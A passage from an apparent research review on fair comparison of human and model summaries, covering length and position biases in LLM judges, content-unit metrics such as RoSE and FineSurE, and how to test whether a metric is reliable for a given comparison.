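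To correct for this, the researchers fitted a logistic regression to people's choices. In outline:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a₁ − a₂ + b × log(L₁ / L₂)

Here p is the probability that people prefer the first summary, a₁ and a₂ are the strengths of the two writers, and L₁ and L₂ are the lengths of the summaries. Setting L₁ = L₂ makes the last term zero, so the formula gives the preference to expect at equal length.

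Correcting for length lowered the preference for the 6.7-billion-parameter model's summaries from 70% to 65%. Length thus accounted for about a quarter of the model's lead over an even split, and for about a third of the gap between it and a model of the same size that had only learned to imitate the authors' summaries.

Length mattered far more in another of the team's comparisons. On CNN/DailyMail, people rated the article's first three sentences (475 characters on average) 6.23 out of 7 and the reference highlights (314 characters on average) 5.54. A linear correction to 314 characters lowered the first rating to 5.68, removing about four fifths of the gap.

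That result depends heavily on the slope. An extra 100 characters was associated with a rating 0.34 points higher among the three-sentence openings, but only 0.14 points higher among the highlights. With the smaller slope, the corrected rating would be about 6.0, and two thirds of the gap would remain.

A *reward model*, which is trained to predict people's choices, can exaggerate their preference for length. Stiennon and colleagues had people make small edits to improve summaries. When an edit shortened the summary, other people preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the reward model the researchers had trained scored it higher only 62.6% of the time.

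Longer summaries don't always rank higher, though. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, Liu and colleagues tested human summaries that were shorter than those of all five recent models, yet readers and LLM judges both ranked the human summaries higher.

### Do LLM judges reward length or content?

Zarei and colleagues asked four models to summarise *Guardian* science articles in at most a tenth of each article's length. When four LLM judges compared the first drafts, the longer summary won about 74% of the pairs that had a winner. The researchers then had the models revise each summary until it was within 10% of the target length. After that, the longer summary won only 57%, and the average difference in length between winner and loser fell from 13 or 14 words to about one.

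Both biased and fair judges would produce this drop. GLM-4.5-Air, which took part in half of the comparisons, wrote first drafts with a median length of 23% of the target. Summaries that short almost certainly leave out important facts, so a judge should usually prefer a longer one. Revision gave the model a chance to add those facts as well as length.

In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) tried to separate length from content, using answers to questions instead of summaries. In 50 pairs, one answer was a padded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long but with no new facts. Llama 3.3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash tended to choose the padded answer, GPT-4o was almost neutral, and Claude Sonnet 4 leaned slightly towards the shorter one. Because the judges differ, an evaluator can't apply one standard correction for length to all of them. In 25 more pairs, Soumik cut a complete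 answer to about 40% of its length, and every judge chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time. Some of what looks like a preference for length is therefore a justified preference for completeness.

### What decides a comparison when lengths are equal?

Zarei and colleagues also showed the judges each pair of equalised summaries in both orders and made them choose a winner each time. In 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and the prompt, the judge chose the same position both times, and so picked a different summary. This *position bias* usually favoured the summary next to the article. When the article came first, DeepSeek-V3.1 chose whichever summary was first in 52% of pairs and whichever was second in 1%.

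The researchers suggest that judges choose by position when they can't distinguish the summaries by quality. This is plausible, but the pairs with reversed verdicts were hardly more alike than the others, with an average embedding similarity of 0.876 compared with 0.868. The team measured position bias only on equalised summaries, so we can't tell from the results whether equal lengths made it worse.

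They then tried three changes to the procedure. The judge rated four criteria separately, could declare a tie, and wrote an analysis of each summary before comparing them. The table shows how often the verdict differed between the two orders, including cases where the judge declared a tie in only one.

| Judge | Text placed first | Overall choice, no ties | Four criteria, no ties | Four criteria, with ties and analysis |
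|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Article | 28.0% | 73.8% | 36.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Summaries | 45.9% | 82.2% | 36.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | Article | 27.1% | 40.3% | 18.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | Summaries | 48.6% | 49.9% | 27.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | Article | 25.2% | 32.8% | 11.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | Summaries | 23.7% | 34.1% | 12.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Article | 53.2% | 40.3% | 18.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Summaries | 32.7% | 37.5% | 13.0% |

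When models judged by criterion, allowing ties and adding analysis together cut disagreement by 44% to 65%. Compared with a simple overall choice, this combined method reduced disagreement by less in most settings, and increased it for GPT-4o-mini with the article first. The comparison with the overall choice is rough because the criterion figures pool four verdicts per pair. Allowing ties in the overall choice without the other changes increased disagreement in six of the eight settings.

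All these figures measure the judges' consistency, not their agreement with people, because nobody rated the summaries. A judge that always declared a tie would be perfectly consistent, and ties made up most of the consistent verdicts. With all three changes, the judges declared a tie in both orders in 51% to 67% of cases and named the same winner in both orders in only 9% to 29%.

### Does layout affect judges too?

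The evidence that bullets, headings and markup influence LLM judges comes from chatbot answers, not summaries. Soumik presented the same content once as plain prose and once in Markdown, a notation for headings, bold type and lists. On 30 pairs, two people chose the Markdown version 57% of the time on average. GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time, and the four other judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. Step-by-step analysis reduced this preference but did not remove it. Two annotators are too few for a precise human figure, but some judges chose Markdown far more often than the two people did.

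Layout is less strongly linked to human votes. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed about 127,000 votes between chatbot answers on Compar:IA, a comparison site run by the French government. When they considered only formatting, a one-standard-deviation increase in bold type went with 20% higher odds of winning. Controlling for length and features of the language reduced this to 11%, equivalent to a chance of winning of about 53% instead of 50%. Lists, the feature closest to a bulleted summary, were no longer significantly associated with winning. *WorldPM* (2025) and *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) likewise found that length mattered more than Markdown.

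These results may not carry over to summaries. Headings and lists help readers navigate a long answer, but a three-sentence summary has little to organise. A judge might even penalise bullets if its definition of coherence requires connected sentences. *Gavel* (2026), an evaluation of legal summaries, rates similarity of layout as a separate item. If one summary is heavily formatted and the other is continuous prose, they get the lowest score, 1 out of 5.

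### Asking for a length

The simplest way to equalise lengths is to put a target in the prompt, but models often miss it. In the *Guardian* experiment, the share of first drafts within 10% of the target was 60% for GPT-OSS-120b, 50% for Qwen3, 20% for Kimi-K2 and 7% for GLM-4.5-Air. Most of the other drafts were too short. The prompt set only a maximum, so these short drafts followed the instruction but still varied in length.

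*LIFEBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) scored 26 models from 0 to 100 on how well they followed length instructions. GPT-4o scored 97 when the instruction set a maximum and 49 when it required an exact length. GPT-4o missed exact targets by an average of 31%, and the best model, o3-mini, by 13%. These averages include targets of up to 8,192 words, far longer than most summaries.

The wording of the prompt affects how closely a model keeps to a requested length. In *BeLLMan* (2025), "exactly N words" worked best of three phrasings for one model. *Plan-and-Write* (2025) found that models given a plain length instruction tended to write too much rather than too little. Evaluators therefore have to count the words themselves before they treat two sets of summaries as equal in length.

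### Revising, selecting and cutting

Zarei and colleagues enforced the word-count target with a revision loop. A program counts the words in each draft and gives the model the difference from the target, and the model rewrites the draft. After five unsuccessful drafts, the loop starts again with a lower stated limit. Only 4 of 800 summaries were still outside the 10% margin after 100 attempts.

The revision loop checks length but not content. A model may add padding when it has room for more words, or drop an important fact when it has to cut. The number of revisions had almost no correlation with the judges' preferences, which is reassuring but doesn't show that the revisions kept the important facts. The loop is also unsuitable for human summaries, because they would no longer be purely human-written after a model revised them.

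Fang and colleagues kept only articles whose human summaries were already close to the length they requested from the models, which left the human text intact. A difference in length therefore can't easily explain why their judges so rarely chose the human summary. But this left only 562 of 4,000 articles, and the finding may not hold for the rest.

Cutting every summary at the same point guarantees equal lengths, but it can do serious damage. The bullets about the flooded library have 15 words and the paragraph has 41. The first 15 words of the paragraph are its first sentence, which mentions neither the books nor the closure. A summariser that had known the limit could have written:

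> A burst main flooded Harwick library, damaging 4,000 local history books; it reopens 12 May.

| Version of the paragraph | Words | ROUGE-1 F1 against the bullets |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 41 | 0.36 |
| Cut after 15 words | 15 | 0.20 |
| Rewritten in 15 words | 15 | 0.60 |

The two short versions have the same length, but one scores three times as high. Cutting summaries to a length limit is fairer when writers know the limit in advance, as they did at DUC 2004. Otherwise it penalises any summary with an important fact at the end.

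### Correcting the score instead of the text

Evaluators can also leave the summaries as they are and adjust the scores. Guo and Vosoughi use their Bayesian network to predict two scores for the same system and document, ŝg at the summary's actual length and ŝr at the reference's length. They then adjust the actual score s:

adjusted score = s − α × s × (ŝg − ŝr) / ŝg

The factor α sets how much of the predicted difference to remove. For example, a summary might score 40 when the predicted score is 42 at its own length and 38 at the reference's length. The adjusted score is then about 36 with α = 1 and about 39 with α = 0.25.

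In a test on 14 older systems, the best setting was 0.25. It raised Kendall's tau with human ratings of coherence by an average of 0.1, which is equivalent to ranking four or five more of the 91 pairs of systems in the same order as the human ratings. Some metrics, including versions of ROUGE, got worse at certain settings. The researchers did not test the adjustment against ratings of content, where removing the effect of length is most likely to do harm.

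A statistical correction for length also needs summaries of similar lengths from both sources. On CNN/DailyMail, the models that Stiennon and colleagues had trained on Reddit produced about half as many tokens as models trained on the news highlights, and the researchers considered the two hard to compare directly. A regression would have had to extrapolate to lengths that one group almost never produced.

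Even with plenty of data, an adjusted ranking is not necessarily more accurate. When Zilinskas and colleagues adjusted for layout, length and language together, 36 of 116 models moved at least ten places. Comparisons with other benchmarks did not show that the adjusted ranking measured ability any better. The researchers recommend publishing both the original and adjusted rankings, because a longer answer may win votes by being more complete.

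### Converting to one layout

For *RM-Bench* (2024), a test of reward models, GPT-4o removed the Markdown from answers with an instruction not to alter the content. An evaluator could do the same with summaries. Deleting bullet marks and bold type is safe, but turning fragments into sentences requires new words. The library bullets might become:

> A burst pipe has flooded the Harwick library and soaked 4,000 local-history books. Its doors are shut until 12 May.

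With this version as the reference, the ROUGE-1 F1 of the 41-word paragraph rises from 0.36 to 0.48, although no facts were added to either text. However, the new reference links the flood to the damaged books more explicitly than the bullets did. That inference is correct here, but in a medical note, a converter that joined two separate observations could imply a cause that the author never claimed.

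Converting prose to bullets has the opposite problem. It removes the words that connect the facts, so a judge can no longer assess how well the writer connected them. Conversion therefore works better for comparing content than for comparing coherence or style.

### When brevity is part of the task

Some summaries, such as headlines and phone alerts, have to be short. If an evaluator adjusts the scores for length, a system that ignores the limit can still come first, even though its summaries don't fit. For such tasks it makes more sense to count an overlong summary as a failure, or to report both the quality of each system's summaries and how often they keep to the limit.

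When the task sets no exact limit, choosing the length is part of the writer's skill. Stiennon and colleagues note that a shorter or longer summary might be better, depending on the desired balance between conciseness and coverage. They corrected the overall preference for length and also plotted preference separately for summaries of different lengths. The model trained on people's choices did better than the model trained by imitation at every length they examined, so its lead did not depend on the length chosen for the comparison.

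## Can the content of two summaries be compared apart from their form?

An evaluator can compare only the facts that two summaries convey, without equalising their length or layout. The evaluator splits one summary into *content units*, each a single fact or claim, and checks whether the other summary conveys each unit in any wording. A bullet and a full sentence that convey the same fact should then score alike.

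The idea goes back to the Pyramid method, which Nenkova and Passonneau introduced in 2004. Experts extracted the units from several people's summaries of a document and searched each candidate summary for them by hand. A unit that appears in five of the human summaries counts for more than one that appears in three (*Artemis*, 2020).

### A worked example

Take the three bullets about the Harwick library as the reference again. The candidate is a new paragraph:

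> A burst water main flooded the Harwick library on Monday night. Nobody was in the building. The flood damaged 4,000 local history books, which the council is now freezing.

| Unit from the bullets | Does the paragraph convey it? |
|---|---|
| A pipe burst | Yes |
| The Harwick library flooded | Yes |
| The flood soaked 4,000 books | Yes |
| The books were on local history | Yes |
| The library is shut until 12 May | No |

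Recall is 4/5, or 0.80. To calculate precision, the evaluator also splits the paragraph, which has seven units. Four are shared, and the other three are that the flood happened on Monday night, that nobody was in the building, and that the council is freezing the books. Precision is 4/7, or 0.57, and F1 is 0.67. Rewriting the paragraph as seven bullets would not change these figures.

ROUGE-1 F1 for the same pair is only 0.31. The faulty bullets, which give the wrong building and month, have a ROUGE-1 F1 of 0.87. They convey three of the five units, so their content F1 is 0.60, lower than the accurate paragraph's.

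The three added facts are all true, but they lower precision as much as three errors would. The evaluator could check them against the article instead of the reference, which raises precision to 1 and F1 to 0.89. But then a candidate that copied the whole article would have perfect recall and precision, so the evaluator would need a separate rule for length to discourage padding.

### How RoSE writes and matches units

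RoSE, the benchmark from *Revisiting the Gold Standard*, applies this approach to 28 summarisers and three datasets: CNN/DailyMail, XSum and SamSum (chat dialogues). Its units are called *atomic content units* (ACUs).

The researchers wrote all the units themselves. For each sentence of a reference, they wrote one unit for the main clause and another for each further fact, repeating only as much of the main clause as the unit needed to make sense. For example, "The library in Harwick has closed until 12 May" would become "The library in Harwick has closed" and "The library has closed until 12 May". Each reference took two to five minutes, and the whole set took about 150 hours.

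Crowd workers who had passed a qualification test then marked each unit as present in or absent from a candidate. They could also see the reference, in case a unit was unclear on its own. The basic score is the share of units present, which is a recall score. To stop long summaries from gaining an advantage, the researchers also defined a normalised score:

normalised score = (units present / all units) × exp(min(0, (1 − |s| / |r|) / α))

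Here |s| and |r| are the lengths of the candidate and reference in words. A candidate no longer than the reference keeps its full score. A smaller α penalizes extra length more heavily. The researchers set α to 2 for CNN/DailyMail, 5 for XSum and 0.5 for SamSum, choosing each value so that scores no longer rose with length.

The library paragraph has 30 words and the bullets have 15. The paragraph's recall of 0.80 would become 0.49 with the CNN/DailyMail setting, 0.65 with the XSum setting and 0.11 with the SamSum setting. The facts are the same each time, so only the treatment of length causes these differences. The correction also moved the system with the shortest summaries from last place to fifth among 12 systems fine-tuned on CNN/DailyMail.

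RoSE contains about 21,800 units, each a single fact, and scores for 22,000 summaries. Workers agreed far more on whether a summary contained a given unit (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.75) than on how well it covered the article on a scale from 1 to 5 (0.22). The yes-or-no question is easier to answer consistently, but this agreement doesn't show that the units are the facts a reader needs.

### Readers preferred the system with the fewest matching facts

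For 100 CNN/DailyMail articles, workers also rated summaries by two fine-tuned systems, T0 and GPT-3, once without seeing the article and once with it.

| Summary | Rating without article | Rating with article | Share of reference units | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.72 | 3.76 | 0.27 | 69.5 |
| BART | 3.58 | 3.52 | 0.37 | 69.5 |
| BRIO | 3.51 | 3.49 | 0.43 | 66.4 |
| T0 | 3.33 | 3.24 | 0.30 | 61.6 |
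| Reference | 2.85 | 2.94 | – | 54.9 |

Readers rated GPT-3's summaries highest, but those summaries scored lowest on content units. They conveyed fewer of the reference's facts than BART's summaries did, evidently because they included different facts. Length can't explain the gap, since the two models' summaries were equally long on average, and wording shouldn't, because workers could accept a fact in any wording.

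This supports the explanation that part of BRIO's lead over GPT-3 in 2022 came from choosing the same facts as the references, an advantage that comparing content doesn't remove.

The readers' ratings are not a neutral standard, though, because readers may have rated summaries more for a style they liked than for the choice of facts. Across the 12 fine-tuned systems, ratings made with the article correlated at 0.93 with ratings made without it, but at −0.09 with the normalised unit score. In a small check on four workers, a worker's ratings made with the article correlated at 0.40 with the same worker's ratings made without it, but at only 0.19 with other workers' ratings made with the article.

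### A2CU and A3CU

*Towards Interpretable and Efficient Automatic Reference-Based Summarization Evaluation* (Liu, Fabbri and colleagues, 2023) automates both steps because manual annotation is slow. In A2CU, a language model fine-tuned on RoSE's units splits the reference into units, and a second model checks whether the candidate implies each one. A3CU skips the units and predicts the final score directly from the two texts. It takes 6% of the time A2CU does but can't show which facts are missing.

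The table shows each metric's Kendall's tau with RoSE's human unit scores, calculated among summaries of the same article and then averaged across articles. The metrics are all recall versions.

| Metric | CNN/DailyMail | XSum | SamSum |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 0.45 | 0.28 | 0.42 |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.47 | 0.29 | 0.44 |
| A3CU | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.47 |
| A2CU | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.56 |
| A2CU with human-written units | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.62 |

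Both metrics agreed with the human unit scores better than ROUGE and BERTScore did, but they had an advantage because they had been trained on other RoSE annotations. Automatic splitting reduced accuracy. As the last row shows, tau was 0.06 to 0.10 higher with human-written units.

The gains are smaller for ranking whole systems. On XSum, both metrics had a tau of 0.79 and ROUGE-1 had 0.71, a difference of one pair of systems out of 28. On CNN/DailyMail, ROUGE-L and A3CU both had 0.88. An evaluator who only wants to know which system conveys the most facts from the references may therefore gain little by replacing ROUGE.

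A trained checker may also fail on a new kind of summary. In one version of A2CU, the second model received the reference as context and was trained on CNN/DailyMail. This version had a system-level tau of 0.88 on CNN/DailyMail but 0.21 on XSum.

### Key facts checked by a language model

FineSurE needs no specially trained model. Song, Su and colleagues (2024), in *FineSurE*, give GPT-4 a list of key facts and a summary with numbered sentences. For each fact, GPT-4 states whether the summary conveys it and in which sentences. Two scores follow:

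completeness = key facts conveyed / all key facts

conciseness = sentences that convey a key fact / all sentences

A separate prompt checks every sentence against the source for errors. The researchers tested the two content scores on REALSumm, which has 2,500 summaries of CNN/DailyMail articles, written by 25 systems, and human labels for each key fact. The table gives each score's Pearson correlation with the human scores for individual summaries, which measures how closely the two sets of scores follow a straight line.

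| Method | Completeness | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|
| G-Eval with GPT-4 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| BERTScore | 0.46 | 0.42 |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| FineSurE, key facts from GPT-4 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| FineSurE, human key facts | 0.69 | 0.51 |

GPT-4's agreement with the human labels on single facts was 0.65 (Krippendorff's alpha), about the same as the 0.66 among the three human annotators. But the comparison with other methods favours FineSurE, because the human scores came from the same list of key facts that FineSurE received. G-Eval's relevance and coherence scores were used in place of completeness and conciseness, though they measure something different. FineSurE still did better when Song and colleagues adapted G-Eval's prompts to those two criteria.

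Layout should not affect completeness, but it does affect conciseness, which is calculated by counting sentences. In the library paragraph, two of three sentences convey a key fact, so conciseness is 0.67. It would be 1 if the writer joined all seven facts into one sentence, and 0.57 if the writer put each fact in its own bullet. When one summary is in bullets and the other in prose, an evaluator should count units in both summaries, as in the worked example.

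### Results from 2026

GPT-4o's meeting minutes illustrate why evaluators want such checks. In *Token Distribution versus Data Volume*, Sood, Gardiner and Condell (2026) had six models write minutes for five collections of meetings, and GPT-4o came last on average BERTScore. For the city council meetings in one collection, its minutes averaged 575 tokens, compared with 101 for the references, and had the highest BERTScore recall of the six models but the lowest precision. They included headings, attendee lists and closing formalities that the references lacked.

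The researchers' main experiments compared versions of Mistral 7B fine-tuned on different mixtures of meetings. For these experiments, they added a judge that works fact by fact, and two annotators re-labelled 741 of its decisions. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. The judge's kappa with the annotators was 0.71 to 0.76 for completeness and 0.57 to 0.63 for faithfulness and conciseness. The annotators' kappa with each other was 0.79 to 0.84.

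The judge was too lenient. When both annotators disagreed with it, it had accepted a fact they rejected in 87% to 94% of cases. Sood and colleagues argue that the differences between systems still hold because one judge scored them all, but that is true only if the judge is equally lenient towards every system, and the annotators checked only one system. A judge that accepted claims more readily in a familiar style would still favour model summaries over human ones.

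One safeguard is to test a checker with a measure that doesn't favor lenient checkers. *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization* (2026) uses balanced accuracy, which averages the share of supported facts the checker accepts and the share of unsupported facts it rejects. If 90% of facts are supported, a checker that accepts everything has an ordinary accuracy of 90% but a balanced accuracy of 50%.

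For the problem of true additions, Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, use two yardsticks. Their references are the authors' conclusions from Cochrane reviews, which assess the medical evidence on a question. Recall is the share of facts in those conclusions that the model's text conveys. For precision, they check the model's facts against the entire review:

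precision = share of facts supported × (1 − share of facts contradicted)

A true detail from the body of the review counts in the model's favour even if the conclusions omit it. If the review supports six of a text's seven facts and contradicts the other, precision is 6/7 × 6/7, or 0.73.

Two doctors labelled samples of about 120 facts for each measure. For recall, the average kappa between the LLM judge and a doctor was 0.70, compared with 0.66 between the doctors. For precision, the figures were 0.51 and 0.52. Checking a fact against a long review was evidently harder for both the doctors and the LLM judge than finding it in a short text.

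Jung and colleagues also submitted the authors' own conclusions as if a model had written them. The F1 was 0.95 instead of 1, so splitting and checking lowered the score by about 0.05 even when the wording was identical. Length still affected the scores, since longer answers generally had higher recall and lower precision.

### Several references against several outputs

In some tasks, such as argument summarisation, both the output and the reference are sets of short statements instead of single texts. The system condenses many arguments about a debate topic into a few main points. In *Argument Summarization and its Evaluation in the Era of Large Language Models*, Altemeyer, Eger and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o mini to count how many of the reference points a system's output covered, and averaged ten runs. Four annotators made the same count for 126 generated summaries. The table shows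 each method's best correlation with the annotators' average.

| Method | All topics together | Within each topic and side |
|---|---|---|
| BERTScore, best match for each reference point | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Model trained to match arguments to points | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.77 | 0.80 |

The researchers tried GPT-4o mini at nine randomness settings, and even the lowest correlations were above 0.72 and 0.74. The annotators' average correlation with one another was 0.70. But a bare count doesn't record which points the model considered covered, so nobody can check its decisions one by one, as they can with FineSurE.

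Llama 3.3's outputs scored poorly on coverage and redundancy combined, which Altemeyer and colleagues attribute to its very short, bullet-like points. Qwen3 wrote full sentences, whereas two of Llama's points were "Offers freedom" and "Has many freedoms". The low score may be fair on content, since these two points mean almost the same thing. But the annotators did not rate any of Llama's outputs, so it is unclear whether GPT-4o mini also marked them down for being terse.

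### The source document as the yardstick

An evaluator can avoid the reference writer's choices by comparing the candidate with the source. *DocAsRef* (Bao, Tu and colleagues, 2022) ran BERTScore as usual but with the source document in place of the reference. The table shows the Spearman correlation of BERTScore F1 with human ratings.

| Rating | SummEval, reference | SummEval, source | Newsroom, reference | Newsroom, source |
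|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.17 | 0.62 |
| Coherence | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.19 | 0.66 |
| Fluency | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.62 |

The improvement was much larger on Newsroom, where a reference can be as short as one sentence. Bao and colleagues suggest that a reference this short is a worse basis for comparison than the article. They also suggest that BERTScore's language model picks out the important words in a document, so a summary scores well only if its own important words match them.

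Copying is another likely reason. A sentence copied from the article has the same tokens in nearly the same context, so their embeddings match almost perfectly, while those of an accurate paraphrase match less closely. In the original library example, all three summaries are accurate, but 95% of the words in the 41-word paragraph also occur in the article, compared with 74% for the single sentence and 67% for the bullets. BERTScore would narrow these gaps by giving partial credit for synonyms, but it would probably rank the three in the same order.

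Rewarding copying can improve agreement with ratings when the summarisers are weak, because copied sentences contain few errors. But it is a disadvantage when good writers rephrase, as the researchers who wrote the BiomedTLDR notes did.

### Mixing source and reference

*Mitigating the Impact of Reference Quality on Evaluation of Summarization Systems* combines the two yardsticks. Its source-based score gives each word sequence in the document a weight, which is high if the sequence is frequent there and rare in other documents. It adds up the weights of the sequences that the summary contains and divides by the total for the document. A copy of the whole document would get the highest score, so the researchers multiply the result by a length penalty.

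The table shows system-level Spearman correlations with human ratings of relevance.

| Score | SummEval | Scientific papers | Government reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.59 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| BERTScore | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.91 |
| Source-based score | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| Source-based score + ROUGE-1 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Source-based score + BERTScore | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.76 |

The mixture helped most where the reference-based metric was weak. On government reports, where both reference-based metrics already worked well, it made both worse. The mixture also held up better than ROUGE-1 alone when the researchers replaced references with random sentences from the source.

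The source-based score depends on exact words, so it gives no credit for a paraphrase. The researchers had no suitable data to test how it handles different degrees of copying. They acknowledge that a program could score highly by extracting the most heavily weighted passages, but they expect other metrics, such as fluency metrics, to detect this. Fluency metrics may not detect it if the program extracts whole sentences, which are usually fluent.

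### What cannot be separated

Content units remove much of the effect of wording and layout, but the reference writer still chooses which facts to include. Another writer might have included the freezing of the library's books and left out what the books are about. The Pyramid method reduces this dependence by using several writers and weighting their units. RoSE uses one reference and counts every unit equally, so in the worked example the library's closure counts only as much as the subject of its books, although a reader planning a visit would care much more about the closure.

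The number of units is also partly arbitrary. The paragraph conveyed four of five units. If an evaluator merged the number of books and their subject into one unit, the paragraph would convey three of four, or 0.75. If the evaluator instead split the library's closure and its date into separate units, it would convey four of six, or 0.67. *QAPyramid* (2024) criticises RoSE's definition of a unit as ambiguous and replaces units with question-answer pairs.

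The RoSE paper accepts that a precise definition of a unit may be impossible, but argues that uneven splitting does not bias comparisons because every candidate is scored against the same units. This argument works for recall, but measuring precision requires splitting each candidate separately, and a program might split terse bullets differently from long sentences.

Another difficulty is that bullets often omit words that a unit needs. "Doors shut until 12 May" makes sense as a separate fact only if someone adds that the doors are the library's. Jung and colleagues include a step that fills such gaps, and doctors judged 96% of the resulting units faithful to the original. But any rewriting can add a claim. In *On the Role of Summary Content Units in Text Summarization Evaluation* (2024), people assessed automatically written units on three criteria, one of which was whether the units contained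 anything absent from the summary.

A content score doesn't measure coherence or readability, so putting a summary's sentences in a confusing order would barely change it. Song and colleagues left out fluency because modern models nearly always write fluently, and they replaced ratings of coherence and relevance with completeness and conciseness. Omitting these qualities loses information when human and model summaries are compared. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, for example, a comparison of content units could have detected that humans led in informativeness, but not that two models led in coherence.

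## How can an evaluator test whether a metric or judge is reliable for a given comparison?

A published correlation with human ratings describes the summaries in one test, and it may not hold for the ones an evaluator wants to compare. Suppose people rank six systems by quality from 1 (worst) to 6 (best), and a metric scores them as follows:

| Systems | Human quality | Metric score |
|---|---|---|
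| Three imitating systems | 1, 2, 3 | 41, 42, 43 |
| Three prompted systems | 4, 5, 6 | 21, 22, 23 |

Within each group, the metric ranks all three pairs as people do, so Kendall's tau is 1. But it misranks all nine pairs that combine an imitating system with a prompted one, so tau for the whole pool is (6 − 9)/15, or −0.2. A paper could correctly report a perfect correlation from either group alone. An evaluator who then used the metric to choose between an imitating and a prompted system would pick the worse one every time. ROUGE-L made a similar but milder error when it ranked fine-tuned models above language models that readers preferred.

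A pooled correlation can also overstate a metric's reliability. If a metric always ranked the better group higher but ordered the systems within each group at random, it would get about 12 of the 15 pairs right, for a tau of 0.6. It would still be useless for choosing between two prompted systems. The evaluator therefore has to test the metric on both kinds of text being compared and calculate tau within each group as well as across the pool. If one side of the comparison is human-written, the test needs rated human summaries too.

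Von Däniken, Deriu and Cieliebak (2024), in *A Measure of the System Dependence of Automated Metrics*, measured this kind of inconsistency in machine translation. Their main example is XCOMET, the metric that agreed most closely with human ratings in a 2023 contest. An XCOMET score of 0.7 corresponded to an average human score of −5.2 for one Chinese–English system and −10.2 for another, on a scale where 0 means no errors.

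To measure the inconsistency, the researchers fit one curve to all the systems that converts metric scores into human ratings. The curve may rise or stay level but never fall. They use it to predict each system's average human rating and subtract the actual average, so a positive result means the metric overrates the system. For XCOMET, the gap between the most overrated and most underrated systems was 2.8 points, while the systems' actual human averages spanned only 4.5 points. In the six-system example, the best such curve is flat at 3.5. The metric overrates the worst imitating system by 2.5 points and underrates the best prompted one by 2.5, so the gap equals the full range of human ratings.

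### Are metrics less reliable for good summaries?

Much of the early evidence for summarisation metrics came from contests whose best systems later researchers treated as baselines. Peyrard (2019), in *Studying Summarization Evaluation Metrics in the Appropriate Scoring Range*, asked whether metrics that agree on summaries from those systems also agree on better ones. He used a search program to generate summaries that scored highly on each of five metrics, then kept those that beat LexRank, an older extractive program, on at least one metric. The table shows Kendall's tau between ROUGE-2 and the other four metrics.

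| Metric compared with ROUGE-2 | Contest summaries | High-scoring summaries |
|---|---|---|
| JS-2, which compares word-pair frequencies | 0.89 | 0.28 |
| S3, trained on human content scores | 0.74 | 0.10 |
| ROUGE with word embeddings | 0.64 | 0.02 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.53 | −0.19 |

Nobody had rated the high-scoring summaries, so Peyrard could not tell which metrics were right.

Bhandari, Gour and colleagues (2020), in *Metrics also Disagree in the Low Scoring Range*, dispute that metrics disagree because the summaries are high quality. They divided summaries into thirds by score and found low agreement between metrics within each third. On the same contest data, tau between BERTScore and ROUGE-2 was 0.66 over the full range but 0.24 in the bottom third, 0.38 in the middle and 0.33 at the top. Summaries with similar scores are hard to rank at any level of quality.

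Peyrard considered this objection and pointed out that his high-scoring range was slightly wider than that of the contest summaries. But his selection rule alone may have lowered the correlations, because it removed summaries that every metric scored low and kept those that only one metric scored high. The two explanations have much the same consequence for an evaluator, because the systems worth comparing today are usually good and similar in quality.

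### Are LLM judges more stable?

Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are Not Yet Human-Level Evaluators for Abstractive Summarization*, had ChatGPT rate summaries by 12 SummEval systems. Its ratings agreed with those of human experts on which system was better in an average of 58.5 of 66 pairs, but in only 7 of the 11 pairs that the experts had rated closest.

The researchers also calculated the correlation between ChatGPT's ratings and the experts' separately for each system. For factual consistency, these correlations differed by up to 0.5 between systems and tended to be lower for better systems, with a tau of −0.64 between a system's quality and its correlation. The same pattern held for GPT-4's relevance ratings, where tau was −0.85.

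Some of this decline may come from a lack of variation in the human ratings rather than from a worse judge. If people give nearly all of a system's summaries 5 out of 5, the correlation can be low even when the judge is as accurate as before. But this explanation doesn't help an evaluator who has to choose between two such systems.

A larger judge is not necessarily more reliable. *Verify with Caution* (2025) tested fact-checking models on eight datasets with at least six systems each. GPT-4-turbo misordered an average of 26% of system pairs, compared with 20% for the much smaller Bespoke-7B. Most of the pairs were too close for the human labels to separate.

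### Which summaries do judges find hard?

A judge can agree with people on average and still go wrong on different summaries. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, tested this with 17 open-weight judges of 0.8 to 14 billion parameters, which rated SummEval's 1,600 summaries on four criteria. The researchers fitted a *many-facet Rasch model*, a statistical model from educational testing, once to the human ratings and once to the judges'. It treats each rating as the result of four influences:

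log(P(c + 1) / P(c)) = quality of the summary − strictness of the rater − strictness of the criterion − threshold for score c + 1

Here P(c) is the probability of score c. The fitted model predicts every rating, and the researchers call a summary hard to judge on a criterion if the actual ratings are far from the predictions.

The judges' and human raters' estimates of quality had a rank correlation of 0.37, which rose to 0.69 when the researchers included only judges with at least 7 billion parameters and expert raters. But the correlation for which cases were hard was 0.09 in both comparisons. More cases were hard for judges than for people on consistency (75% against 51%), but fewer were on coherence (35% against 57%).

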